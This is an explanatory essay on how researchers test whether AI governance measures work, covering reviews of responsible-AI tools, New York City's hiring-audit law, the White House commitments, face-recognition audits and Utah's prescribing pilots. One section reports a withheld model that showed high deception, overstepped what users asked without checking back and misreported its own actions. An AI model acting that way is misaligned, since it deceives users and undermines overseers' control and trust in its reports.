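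Usability still matters, because a tool that nobody can use won't change anything, but it isn't evidence of effectiveness, and the two can conflict. Some tools are meant to interrupt developers' normal work and make them think, but a usability test may reward a tool for fitting smoothly into that work. According to one evaluation that compared an automated tool with an interactive one, automation saved time but could leave users with less understanding.

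Berman and colleagues chose their tools for variety, so four in 37 isn't an estimate for the whole field. They also couldn't see tests that companies kept private. Two of the three authors worked at Google, and some had helped develop such tools, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence. They admit that effectiveness is hard to measure, partly because people disagree about what fairness means and software changes while researchers study it.

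Berman and colleagues knew of no central collection of evaluations for responsible-AI tools, and they see education as a possible model. The US Department of Education runs the What Works Clearinghouse, which assesses evaluations of teaching programmes and publishes the results for schools. Schools are messy places for research too, since pupils change classes and teachers go on strike.

### What later reviewers counted

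Two later reviews cover more material, but neither fills the gap. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 226 tools in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* and checked whether the tools' creators had validated them in any way. They found some validation for 82 (36.3%). They report 151 without any, but 226 minus 82 is 144, which matches their figure of 63.7%.

The 36.3% is an upper limit on the share of tools with evidence of effectiveness, and the real share is probably far lower. Kuehnert and colleagues counted hypothetical case studies and tests of whether code runs as validation, along with real-world pilots. Their examples of validated tools include *From ethical AI frameworks to tools*, a review of other people's tools that they also used as a source. Two of them labelled some of the tools independently and agreed well on who each tool was for and which stage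 of development it addressed, but they don't give an agreement score for whether a tool counted as validated, which is the label that matters most here.

They also found that only 11.0% of the validated tools addressed the people who use AI systems in their work, and 9.8% addressed the communities those systems affect. Most of the tools for affected communities help them only after a system is in use. If developers are the main users of a tool, its evaluators will ask developers what they think of it, and may never contact people affected by the AI system, such as rejected loan applicants.

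In the protocol they registered in advance for *The Moral Check*, Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026) listed rates of harm reduction among the results that would make a study eligible. Some of the 130 studies they combined measured how often attackers got past a model's safeguards, which is at least a test of the system itself. But many of the measures they list as currently in use are process measures, such as whether documents are complete, whether organisations file audits on time and how well organisations follow checklists. They rate the evidence on documentation and impact assessments as strong for process and weak for outcomes.

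They also report a "near-zero correlation" between paperwork and safety outcomes but give no figure. Calculating a correlation requires measurements of both, and they complain that studies rarely measure harm. The evidence they describe supports a weaker claim, that researchers don't know how paperwork and safety are related.

The search could have missed relevant evaluations because, in three of the five databases, a study had to contain a phrase such as "pacing problem" (the idea that technology develops faster than the rules for it) or "regulatory lag". A trial of AI audits that didn't use this vocabulary would not have appeared in those results. The review also reports 589 search records in one place and 4,286 in another. Amin and colleagues say in one passage that they excluded 388 reports for being the wrong kind of document, and in another that they did so for low quality. Registering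 a protocol doesn't correct such problems in the finished review.

Amin and colleagues began by looking for outcomes, but their review ended with another framework that needs testing. They coded the studies under four "strategic pillars" of their own and built the framework on the same pillars. It includes a "Moral Check Index" from 0 to 100, and a company may release a model only if it scores at least 80 and breaches no critical safety limit. They justify the index with theories of how people make choices, not with data on which models caused harm.

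### Rating confidence in a finding

Health researchers have a procedure for rating how much confidence to place in a qualitative finding. Lewin, Booth and colleagues (2018) introduce it in *Applying GRADE-CERQual to qualitative evidence synthesis findings* as a way to make explicit the judgements that reviewers would otherwise make informally. Reviewers rate their confidence that a finding reasonably represents the thing it describes, such as patients' feelings about a treatment. They start by assuming high confidence in each finding, then look for problems in four areas and lower the rating to moderate, low or very low if the problems are serious enough.

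GRADE-CERQual doesn't rate effects, so reviewers could have high confidence that officials find audits burdensome without knowing whether audits prevent wrong decisions. Health researchers rate numerical estimates of effects with the related GRADE system, which considers factors such as bias and imprecision. In the healthy-eating review, GRADE-CERQual would therefore suit the themes from children's views, and GRADE would suit the combined trial results.

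Lewin and colleagues define a review finding as one that rests on data from primary studies. By that definition, a synthesis of AI guidelines has no findings to rate. *Occupational Therapy Within Integrated Community Care Systems* (2026), which covered both studies and policy material, is a useful precedent. It applied GRADE-CERQual to the qualitative findings but not to documented policy arrangements or statements of expert opinion.

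The four areas are still useful as questions. The table applies them to Gagua and colleagues' finding on audits and to Jobin and colleagues' finding that 73 of 84 documents mention transparency.

| Area | Audits turn symbolic in fragmented organisations | AI guidelines agree on transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Methodological limitations: did the studies have sound methods? | Reviewers can check each case study | Guidelines have no study methods to check |
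| Coherence: does the finding fit the data clearly? | Only partly, because the reviewers inferred the mechanism | Only partly, because issuers mean different things by transparency |
| Adequacy: are the data rich and plentiful? | One case study of symbolic compliance | Many documents, often with little detail |
| Relevance: do the data apply to the question? | Yes for European public bodies, less clearly for private companies | Yes for what issuers favour, no for what reduces harm |

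A cautious reviewer would probably have low or very low confidence in the audit finding. More case studies, or studies that record the mechanism directly, could raise that rating. The transparency finding can be accurate as a count and still have no rating, and adding another hundred guidelines wouldn't change that. A missing rating is different from a very low one, which means reviewers have looked at relevant studies and found them weak.

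Reviewers often misapply GRADE-CERQual. *The use of GRADE-CERQual in qualitative evidence synthesis* (Wainwright, Zahroh and colleagues, 2023) found 233 reviews that had applied it, and excluded 97 from detailed assessment because of serious errors. Some reviewers had used it to grade individual studies or the whole review, and others had applied it to quantitative data. More than half of the remaining reviews also departed from the guidance. Most of the research team had helped develop or coordinate the procedure, but colleagues outside the coordinating group did much of the assessment. If an AI governance review reports "high confidence (GRADE-CERQual)", readers should check which finding the rating covers and whether any primary studies support it.

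## Studies of whether rules are followed

Reviewers who look for outcomes depend on researchers who study what happened after a rule took effect. These researchers often start by checking whether companies complied.

### From text to harm

A governance document reduces harm only if companies comply with it, complying changes how they build or use AI, and that change prevents harm.

Suppose a city requires bias audits, and 100 companies use hiring software. Sixty post an audit, but 25 of them already commissioned audits before the law. Of the other 35, ten change their software and the rest comply only symbolically. The changes lead to fewer wrongful rejections at four of the ten. A study of compliance would report a rate of 60%, although the law reduced harm at only four companies.

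| Link | What a study needs | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to compliance | A list of who the rule covers and a record of what each one did | The share that followed the rule | Whether they would have done the same without it |
| Compliance to changed behaviour | Records from before the rule, or from similar companies outside it | That the rule altered how companies build, buy or use AI | Whether the change helped anyone |
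| Changed behaviour to reduced harm | A measured outcome and an estimate of the counterfactual | That the change prevented harm | Whether it would do so elsewhere |

A company may also give up its hiring software to escape the audit rule. A count of posted audits would miss this change in behaviour.

### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains that employers may not use an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless it has had a bias audit in the past year, information about the audit is public, and the candidates or employees have been notified. Outsiders can therefore look for the audit information.

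The auditor must be independent and calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. Dividing each group's rate by the highest rate gives an "impact ratio". In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

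For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The team drew the employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so professional jobs are probably over-represented. After checking what the students found and emailing the employers, the team had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

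Wright and colleagues do not call the 5% figure mass disobedience, although it looks like it. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. An employer meets this condition by relying on the tool's score alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or letting it overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet this condition. If two employers use the same software, only the one that relies on it heavily needs an audit.

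Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for a missing audit. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit and be withholding it, or may have posted it somewhere hard to find. It may also have told candidates about the tool by email or post, which the law allows and the students couldn't see. Only some of these would be breaches. Outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a breach because they don't know which employers the law covers, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

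The compliance rate is unclear without knowing how many of the 267 employers used covered tools. If only 14 did, all of them may have complied. If 100 did, the rate was at most 14%, and if 200 did, at most 7%. The 14 published audits may not all count as compliance either, since some companies publish audits that the law may not require. One posted its audit under a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered.

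Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, a claim no outsider could verify. Another said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. This is the clearest sign in the study that the law changed anyone's behaviour. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, since they now face human reviewers, for whom employers don't have to publish impact ratios.

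### What the posted audits reveal

Some of the 18 reports were duplicates, because employers had posted the same document as their software vendor. The 13 distinct reports contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. A reader could conclude that hiring software in New York is mostly fair.

Auditors interviewed for a companion study, however, said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a motive to withhold a low ratio, because the top fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a published low ratio could become evidence in a more expensive federal case.

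A hypothetical example shows how much selective publication could matter. Suppose 400 of 1,000 tools fall below 0.8. If 20% of employers with good results publish them, and 2% of those with bad results do, the public sees 120 good audits and 8 bad ones. About 6% of the published audits would show a problem, although 40% of the tools have one. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers published selectively, but say their data are fully consistent with it.

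Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports published by November 2024. They also identify weaknesses in the audits, including missing information about applicants' sex or race. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9, but the employer has 50 more applicants whose sex it didn't record. If all 50 were women and the tool selected ten of them, the true ratio is (55 ÷ 150) ÷ 0.5, or 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools' ratios could be below 0.8 once they allowed for such gaps. This shows only that ratios this low are possible, since the applicants with missing data could also have done better than the rest.

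For tools that score candidates, the audits report the share of each group that scores above the median. This is a poor guide to outcomes when an employer interviews only the top tenth, because very few women could reach the interview even if men and women score above the median equally often. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The ratios could therefore change from one year to the next because the auditor changed.

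The law was also supposed to work by letting job seekers avoid employers with biased tools. The students found this nearly impossible. They clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success, and none of the reports explained its figures well enough to guide a decision. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. This is true for anyone limited to public documents, but the city could ask employers directly.

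### How the city checked

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforced New York City's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm offers bias audits.

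DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how companies posted the results. Some companies may have had more than one violation, so the count doesn't give a rate of non-compliance. But the gap between the two reviews is a serious reliability problem.

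Timko and Schmidt report that the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, which Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. Neither review therefore covered employers that had published no audits. These are the employers for which null compliance makes outside research useless and an official with legal powers could have helped most.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It was unlikely to see any, because its complaints line lost most of the test calls and its review covered only companies that had published. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain, or to set up a way to find breaches without waiting for complaints. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller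 found that the law allows it and that DCWP rarely did so.

Enforcement may now change. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a more aggressive DCWP under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. If DCWP starts checking employers directly, researchers could compare the number of posted audits before and after. A rise would be good evidence that enforcement leads employers to publish audits, but not that hiring had become fairer.

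### Scoring promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. Their promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. The share of signatories that kept a promise can be calculated out of a known total of 16 companies.

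Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment on outside reporting of flaws, for example, became two indicators: whether a company offers rewards or prizes for finding weaknesses, and whether its existing "bug bounty" programme covers AI systems. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met the indicator.

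The average score was 53.3%, with a standard deviation of 19.5 points. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%. Companies did best on watermarking and other ways of tracing AI-made content (92%) and worst on protecting model weights (23%).

Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. If each researcher awarded points about as often as they appear in the final scores, the two would have agreed on about 50% by chance, and kappa would be roughly 0.5, which is "moderate" on the usual scale. The whole team settled the other 117 cases, about seven per company, by discussion. One indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small gaps between companies, such as Anthropic's 80.0% and Google's 76.7%, mean little.

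The average for model weight security is also inconsistent, at 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets no points for security in the text but all three in the table of scores. Those three points barely change the overall average, but they determine whether Palantir is among the worst or the best companies on security.

#### What a zero means

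Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to report publicly. A company could therefore protect its model weights well and still score zero because it disclosed nothing, perhaps to avoid helping an attacker. Unlike New York's researchers, Wang and colleagues knew who had to comply, but they couldn't see what companies did in private. They argue that companies could still disclose more without weakening security, since each security indicator was met by at least one company.

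A point can also overstate compliance. Eight of the companies received full marks for watermarking although they don't make models that produce sound or images. Removing their 32 points and the corresponding indicators lowers the overall share from 53% to 50%. Meta earned the point for protecting children through partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even when a company also did something contradictory, because the commitments were too vague to support a stricter test.

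Wang and colleagues' scores can't show the "impact and efficacy" of the commitments, which they set out to understand, because they have no scores from before the companies signed or for companies that didn't sign. Their automated searches asked what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, but the first companies signed in July, so some of the credited work may predate the commitments. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the next eight 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the high scores reflect practices that made it easy for those companies to sign.

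Researchers could learn more from the same rubric if they applied it to each company's documents from early 2023 and again later, and did the same for a few comparable companies that made no promise. Wang and colleagues ask for something simpler, a public report from each company six months after it makes a commitment, partly to clarify what the commitment led it to do differently.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

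Outsiders rarely see a standard change a decision. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that The Wall Street Journal had reported the cancellation earlier that day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting its own actions.

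This is better evidence of changed behaviour than anything in the White House scores, because OpenAI planned to release the model, tested it, and then decided not to. The explanation still comes from OpenAI, and commercial reasons may have played a part. But the decision fits the company's other conduct in 2026. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August the company expanded safety testing and paused some internal work because it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in an upcoming model. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra also describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff use it. OpenAI was among the companies that failed Wang and colleagues' indicator on empowering trust and safety teams at the end of 2024, and a cancelled launch is more persuasive evidence on that point than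 a policy document.

Nobody can observe the harm avoided or the benefits lost when a company holds back a model, because the public never used it. Similarly, a bank never learns which of the loan applicants it turned down would have repaid. Researchers could estimate the harm by relating earlier models' test scores to the incidents those models caused after release. But companies hold back the models with the worst scores, so there would be no data where the estimate is most needed.

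One cancelled launch also doesn't show how good the tests are. To judge that, researchers would need to know how many models passed and then caused the kind of harm the tests were meant to catch, and how many failed but would have been harmless.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The objection is sound even if the decision was correct, since a company that sets its own threshold for release can lower it when a competitor gets ahead. A regulator could publish the threshold and apply it to every developer, which would make compliance much easier to study, though it still couldn't observe what a blocked model would have done.

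## Studies of whether harm falls

Researchers have counted the audits posted in New York City. With a measured outcome and a suitable comparison group, they can also estimate whether a rule reduced harm.

### Designs that can show an effect

In a randomised trial, researchers draw lots to decide which firms are audited, which removes selection bias on average, and later compare the two groups' error rates. They can also calculate how large a gap chance alone would produce. Few AI rules are introduced this way, because a law usually covers every firm in its scope from the same day, and a regulator who believes in audits may not want to leave half the firms without one.

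A staggered introduction avoids part of this difficulty. Every firm eventually has the audit, but the firms start in different months, so researchers can compare those that have begun with those still waiting. If researchers choose the order at random, the study is a randomised trial spread over time.

The analysis can mislead, though, when firms start audits at different times. Suppose audits cut errors by two points in a firm's first year and by another two in its second. If a firm that starts a year late is compared with the early firms, its audit will seem to have done nothing, because both improve by two points that year. Comparing it with firms that haven't started yet avoids this error.

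Often researchers have no say over who adopts a measure or when. They can still compare how much each group changed, a design called difference-in-differences. Take a group of firms that had audits and a group that didn't:

| | Error rate before | Error rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited firms | 20% | 12% | −8 points |
| Unaudited firms | 20% | 15% | −5 points |

effect = (12 − 20) − (15 − 20) = −8 + 5 = −3 points

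An auditor could truthfully advertise that errors fell by 8 points among its clients. But errors also fell by 5 points at firms without audits, perhaps because both groups bought better software from the same suppliers, so the estimated effect of the audits is 3 points.

That estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without audits, the audited firms' error rate would also have fallen by 5 points. Nobody can observe this. The assumption is more believable if the two groups' error rates moved together for several years before the audits, but they could still have diverged afterwards for other reasons. Firms might commission an audit after an unusually bad year and then recover anyway, which would make the audits look more effective than they were. Unaudited firms may also clean up their software because they expect to be audited next. Part of their 5-point fall would then be an effect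 of the audits, and the 3-point estimate would be too low.

Groups that start from different levels are harder to compare. Suppose the error rate falls from 30% to 18% at audited firms and from 10% to 5% at unaudited firms. If, without audits, the rate would have fallen by the same number of points in both groups, the audited firms would have reached 25%, so the audits lowered their rate by 7 points. If it would have halved in both groups, the audited firms would have reached 15%, so the audits raised their rate by 3 points. The data are the same in both cases, so the researcher has to defend one of the two assumptions.

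### The companies that an audit named

The best-known study of what an AI audit changed concerns software that classifies photographed faces as male or female. MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* describes the first audit, which tested three commercial programs on the faces of 1,270 parliamentarians. In the worst case, a program misclassified more than one in three darker-skinned women, compared with the half that random guessing would misclassify. The auditors sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018.

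In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on the same photographs in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, May 2017 → August 2018 | Errors on lighter-skinned men, May 2017 → August 2018 | Errors on all faces, May 2017 → August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% → 17.0% | 0.3% → 0.3% | 12.1% → 4.4% |
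| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% → 4.1% | 0.8% → 0.5% | 9.9% → 1.6% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% → 1.5% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 6.2% → 0.5% |
| Kairos | No | no test → 22.5% | no test → 0.0% | no test → 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | no test → 31.4% | no test → 0.0% | no test → 8.7% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit, and errors fell most for the group that had the most. By August 2018 the two unnamed companies made more errors overall than any of the three.

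This comparison is not a difference-in-differences because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. If Amazon's program failed on 50% of darker-skinned women that year, it later improved by about 19 points, as much as Microsoft's and slightly more than IBM's, and being named made little difference. If it failed on 31%, it did not improve while the others did. The published figures are consistent with either possibility.

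Other details suggest that the audit had an effect. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their new versions, which a general improvement in the technology would not explain. IBM released its version 66 days after hearing from the auditors. The audit may have prompted this quick release, or IBM may already have been working on an update.

The comparison also covers only five companies, which the researchers chose for market position, public conduct or, in Amazon's case, sales to police. Kairos had responded publicly to the first audit before the second took place, so it was not an unaffected comparison. A company might also have tuned its program to faces like those in the test, though this is less likely because Raji and Buolamwini had not shared the photographs with any company.

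IBM reported an error rate of only 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but it counted only the answers its program gave with at least 99% confidence. A regulator who relied on that figure instead of Raji and Buolamwini's measurements would have missed most of the remaining errors.

Even a proven effect would have been on mislabelled photographs, not on harms such as injuries or wrongful arrests. As a side effect, IBM responded to the weaknesses the audit had exposed by building a more varied dataset from Flickr photographs, without giving the people in them a chance to consent to this use.

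### Face recognition after the audit

Police use face recognition software to identify people, which is a different task from guessing their sex. In 2019 NIST, the American standards agency, published tests of such software on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The software can wrongly match two people (a false positive) or fail to match two photographs of one person (a false negative). In many but not all of the algorithms, false positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, and were highest for West and East African and East Asian people. False negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than three. Three companies had improved their software for guessing sex, but this had evidently not fixed face recognition across the industry.

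NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a set of tables last updated in March 2025, still lists the groups on which each algorithm performs worst and best. It also explains why false negatives and false positives need different remedies. Poor lighting can make a program miss a match for a dark-skinned traveller, so better cameras would help. False positives occur even with excellent photographs, for instance because the developer trained the program on too few faces from some groups. A rule on image quality would do little to reduce them.

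Face recognition has become much more accurate overall. Grother, who works on NIST's tests, plots successive algorithms from one Denver company between 2017 and 2026 and labels the result "broad durable gains". General progress of this kind accounts for the 5 points at the unaudited firms in the worked example. In any study that compares face recognition before and after a rule, without a comparison group, this progress will look like an effect of the rule. Grother also warns that some organisations still use old algorithms, so gains in the laboratory may not reach a police station.

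Some American cities, including San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, have restricted official use of face recognition. Because the restrictions began on different dates, researchers could in principle compare wrongful arrests linked to the technology across cities before and after each rule. But known cases are rare. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, so nearly every city would have zero known cases both before and after its rule. Researchers would do better with a more frequent outcome, such as the share of suggested matches that detectives later reject, but police forces would first have to record it.

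A ban stops errors by the banned system. Federal regulators barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years, after false matches led staff to confront innocent customers. It is harder to say whether Rite Aid's staff now accuse fewer innocent people, because guards relying on their own judgement also make mistakes.

Studies of data-protection law face two further problems. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in every member state on the same day in May 2018, so researchers can't compare early and late adopters inside the Union. Comparing European companies with American ones is also difficult, because many American companies serve Europeans and had to comply as well. The law also requires companies to report many data breaches to a regulator, so reported breaches could rise while actual breaches fell.

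### Why incident databases cannot give rates

Public databases of AI incidents have the same weakness on a larger scale. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite Stanford's counts of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They read the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check its safety. That may be true, but the counts combine three quantities:

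reported incidents = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

The count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. The implications for AI safety depend on the other two quantities, and the databases record neither.

| If the number of uses | and the share of harms reported | then harms per use |
|---|---|---|
| stayed the same | stayed the same | rose by 55% |
| doubled | stayed the same | fell by 22% |
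| doubled | doubled | fell by 61% |
| stayed the same | halved | roughly tripled |

Williams and Scurrell say the counts are severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and laws require reports only above a high threshold. The undercount probably distorts the trend too, because the share of harms that people report is likely to change from year to year with press interest, new reporting laws and the effort of the editors who collect the cases. Reporting is also selective, since a deepfake that costs a company $25 million makes the news but a wrongly rejected job application rarely does.

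So if a country made incident reporting compulsory and its companies became safer as a result, its recorded incidents would probably still rise in the first year. Incident databases are more useful for finding out that a kind of harm exists and how it came about than for measuring whether it has fallen. The nine wrongful arrests show that police sometimes act on a bad match without checking it properly, even though nobody knows how many face searches they ran in total.

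### Medical devices and hospitals

Medicine ought to offer better evidence, since hospitals record patients' outcomes whether or not they use AI. But Williams and Scurrell, citing Dolin and colleagues, report that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have a plan for monitoring after release. For the rest, nobody has committed in advance to collecting the data that would show whether a tool harms patients.

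Recall counts, which regulators publish, are an unreliable substitute for data on harm, because a recall happens only after somebody finds a fault. The counts therefore depend on detection as well as danger. Suppose two groups of 100 devices each contain 12 with a dangerous fault. Hospitals monitor the first group and find 10 of the faulty devices. Nobody monitors the second group, and people find 4 by accident. The monitored group has more than twice as many recalls, but only 2 dangerous devices remain in use, compared with 8 in the other group.

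Comparing recall rates for devices that were and were not tested on patients before approval would also be hard to interpret, because developers may test the riskiest devices most thoroughly. A fair comparison would have to match devices by what they do and how much damage an error could cause.

A hospital group could test whether monitoring a diagnostic tool reduces harm by introducing the monitoring in one hospital after another, in random order. It would compare missed diagnoses or deaths with and without monitoring, since staff record these the same way in every hospital. Measuring how often the tool agrees with doctors would be easier, but it would not measure harm to patients.

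### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company, for a limited period and with conditions. The office presents these pilots as a way to gather data on AI's effects before the state makes policy.

The newest pilot began in October 2026 and lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then check a sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

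The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the conditions in more detail. In the first stage, two physicians must approve each prescription. A company may apply to move to the next stage only if its AI and the physicians agree at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed no "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy or an age under 18 that must end the automated process. The AI can prescribe only low-risk skin treatments, such as azelaic acid. A severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours and returns the system to full physician review. The company also files monthly safety summaries, and outside auditors examine de-identified patient records. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the pilot to 12 months from launch and states that the arrangement is not an endorsement.

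This is much better than a principle in favour of human oversight. The state will know how many people used the system, which it could not learn from any incident database. Physicians review the AI's recommendations in advance, so each one they reject is a prescription that would have gone out without them. Researchers can rarely observe this. The office can count the errors that the physicians stopped, but it still has to judge how much harm each would have done.

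The *FAQ* mentions no comparison group of patients who see a doctor in the usual way. The 95% threshold measures the AI's agreement with physicians, who can be wrong or can approve a doubtful recommendation because the AI made it first. If the AI and the physicians agreed on 95 of the first 100 patients, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%.

#### The first results

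An earlier pilot gives an example of such data. Since January 2026 the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 medicines, at $4 per renewal. Its physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before renewal and the next 1,000 afterwards. TechBuzz News (2026) reports that the pilot will track safety, cost, how promptly patients get refills and whether they keep taking their medicine.

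Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives figures that Doctronic reported to the state and that journalists obtained. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. The company says its system agreed with doctors 97% of the time and that there were no adverse events. In January, Deseret News (2026) reported the company's claim that the system agreed with physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time.

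Zero adverse events is good news, but the sample is small. If one AI renewal in every 200 caused an adverse event, 600 renewals would still include none about 5% of the time, so the data can't rule out that rate. The renewals the AI completed were probably also simpler, since the system refers complicated cases to a human, so their safety record may not apply to the other three-quarters of requests.

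Without a comparison group, a count of adverse events among users also leaves out the harm the service prevented, since some patients might otherwise have run out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment. It leaves out any harm that an ordinary consultation would have caught, too. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, urges wariness about the Utah model. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot in a letter of April 2026. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). But Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, found meaningful safeguards in the pilot, according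 to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Outcomes from a comparison group would help to settle whether those safeguards are enough.

Utah could run such a study with little effort. The state originally let Doctronic move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now requires 250 in each group of medicines. Some groups will therefore move to lighter review before others, which amounts to a staggered introduction. The order isn't random, because common medicines will qualify sooner. When several groups qualify at about the same time, the office could draw lots to decide which moves first, then compare how many errors pharmacists and patients report in each.

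Acne would suit a full randomised trial. Nolla could randomly assign willing patients to its AI or to a physician, and dermatologists could score photographs of their skin after three months without knowing who had prescribed. Detecting a difference in improvement might take a few hundred patients, but detecting a difference in safety would take far more. Showing that one route halves the rate of a side effect from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300 patients in each group, which is about the number of requests Doctronic's pilot had in nine months.

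## How much evidence to require before acting

Most proposed AI rules will never be tested in a randomised trial, and a government that waited for one would often wait for years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Researchers disagree about which of these risks governments should take.

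### The case for a high bar

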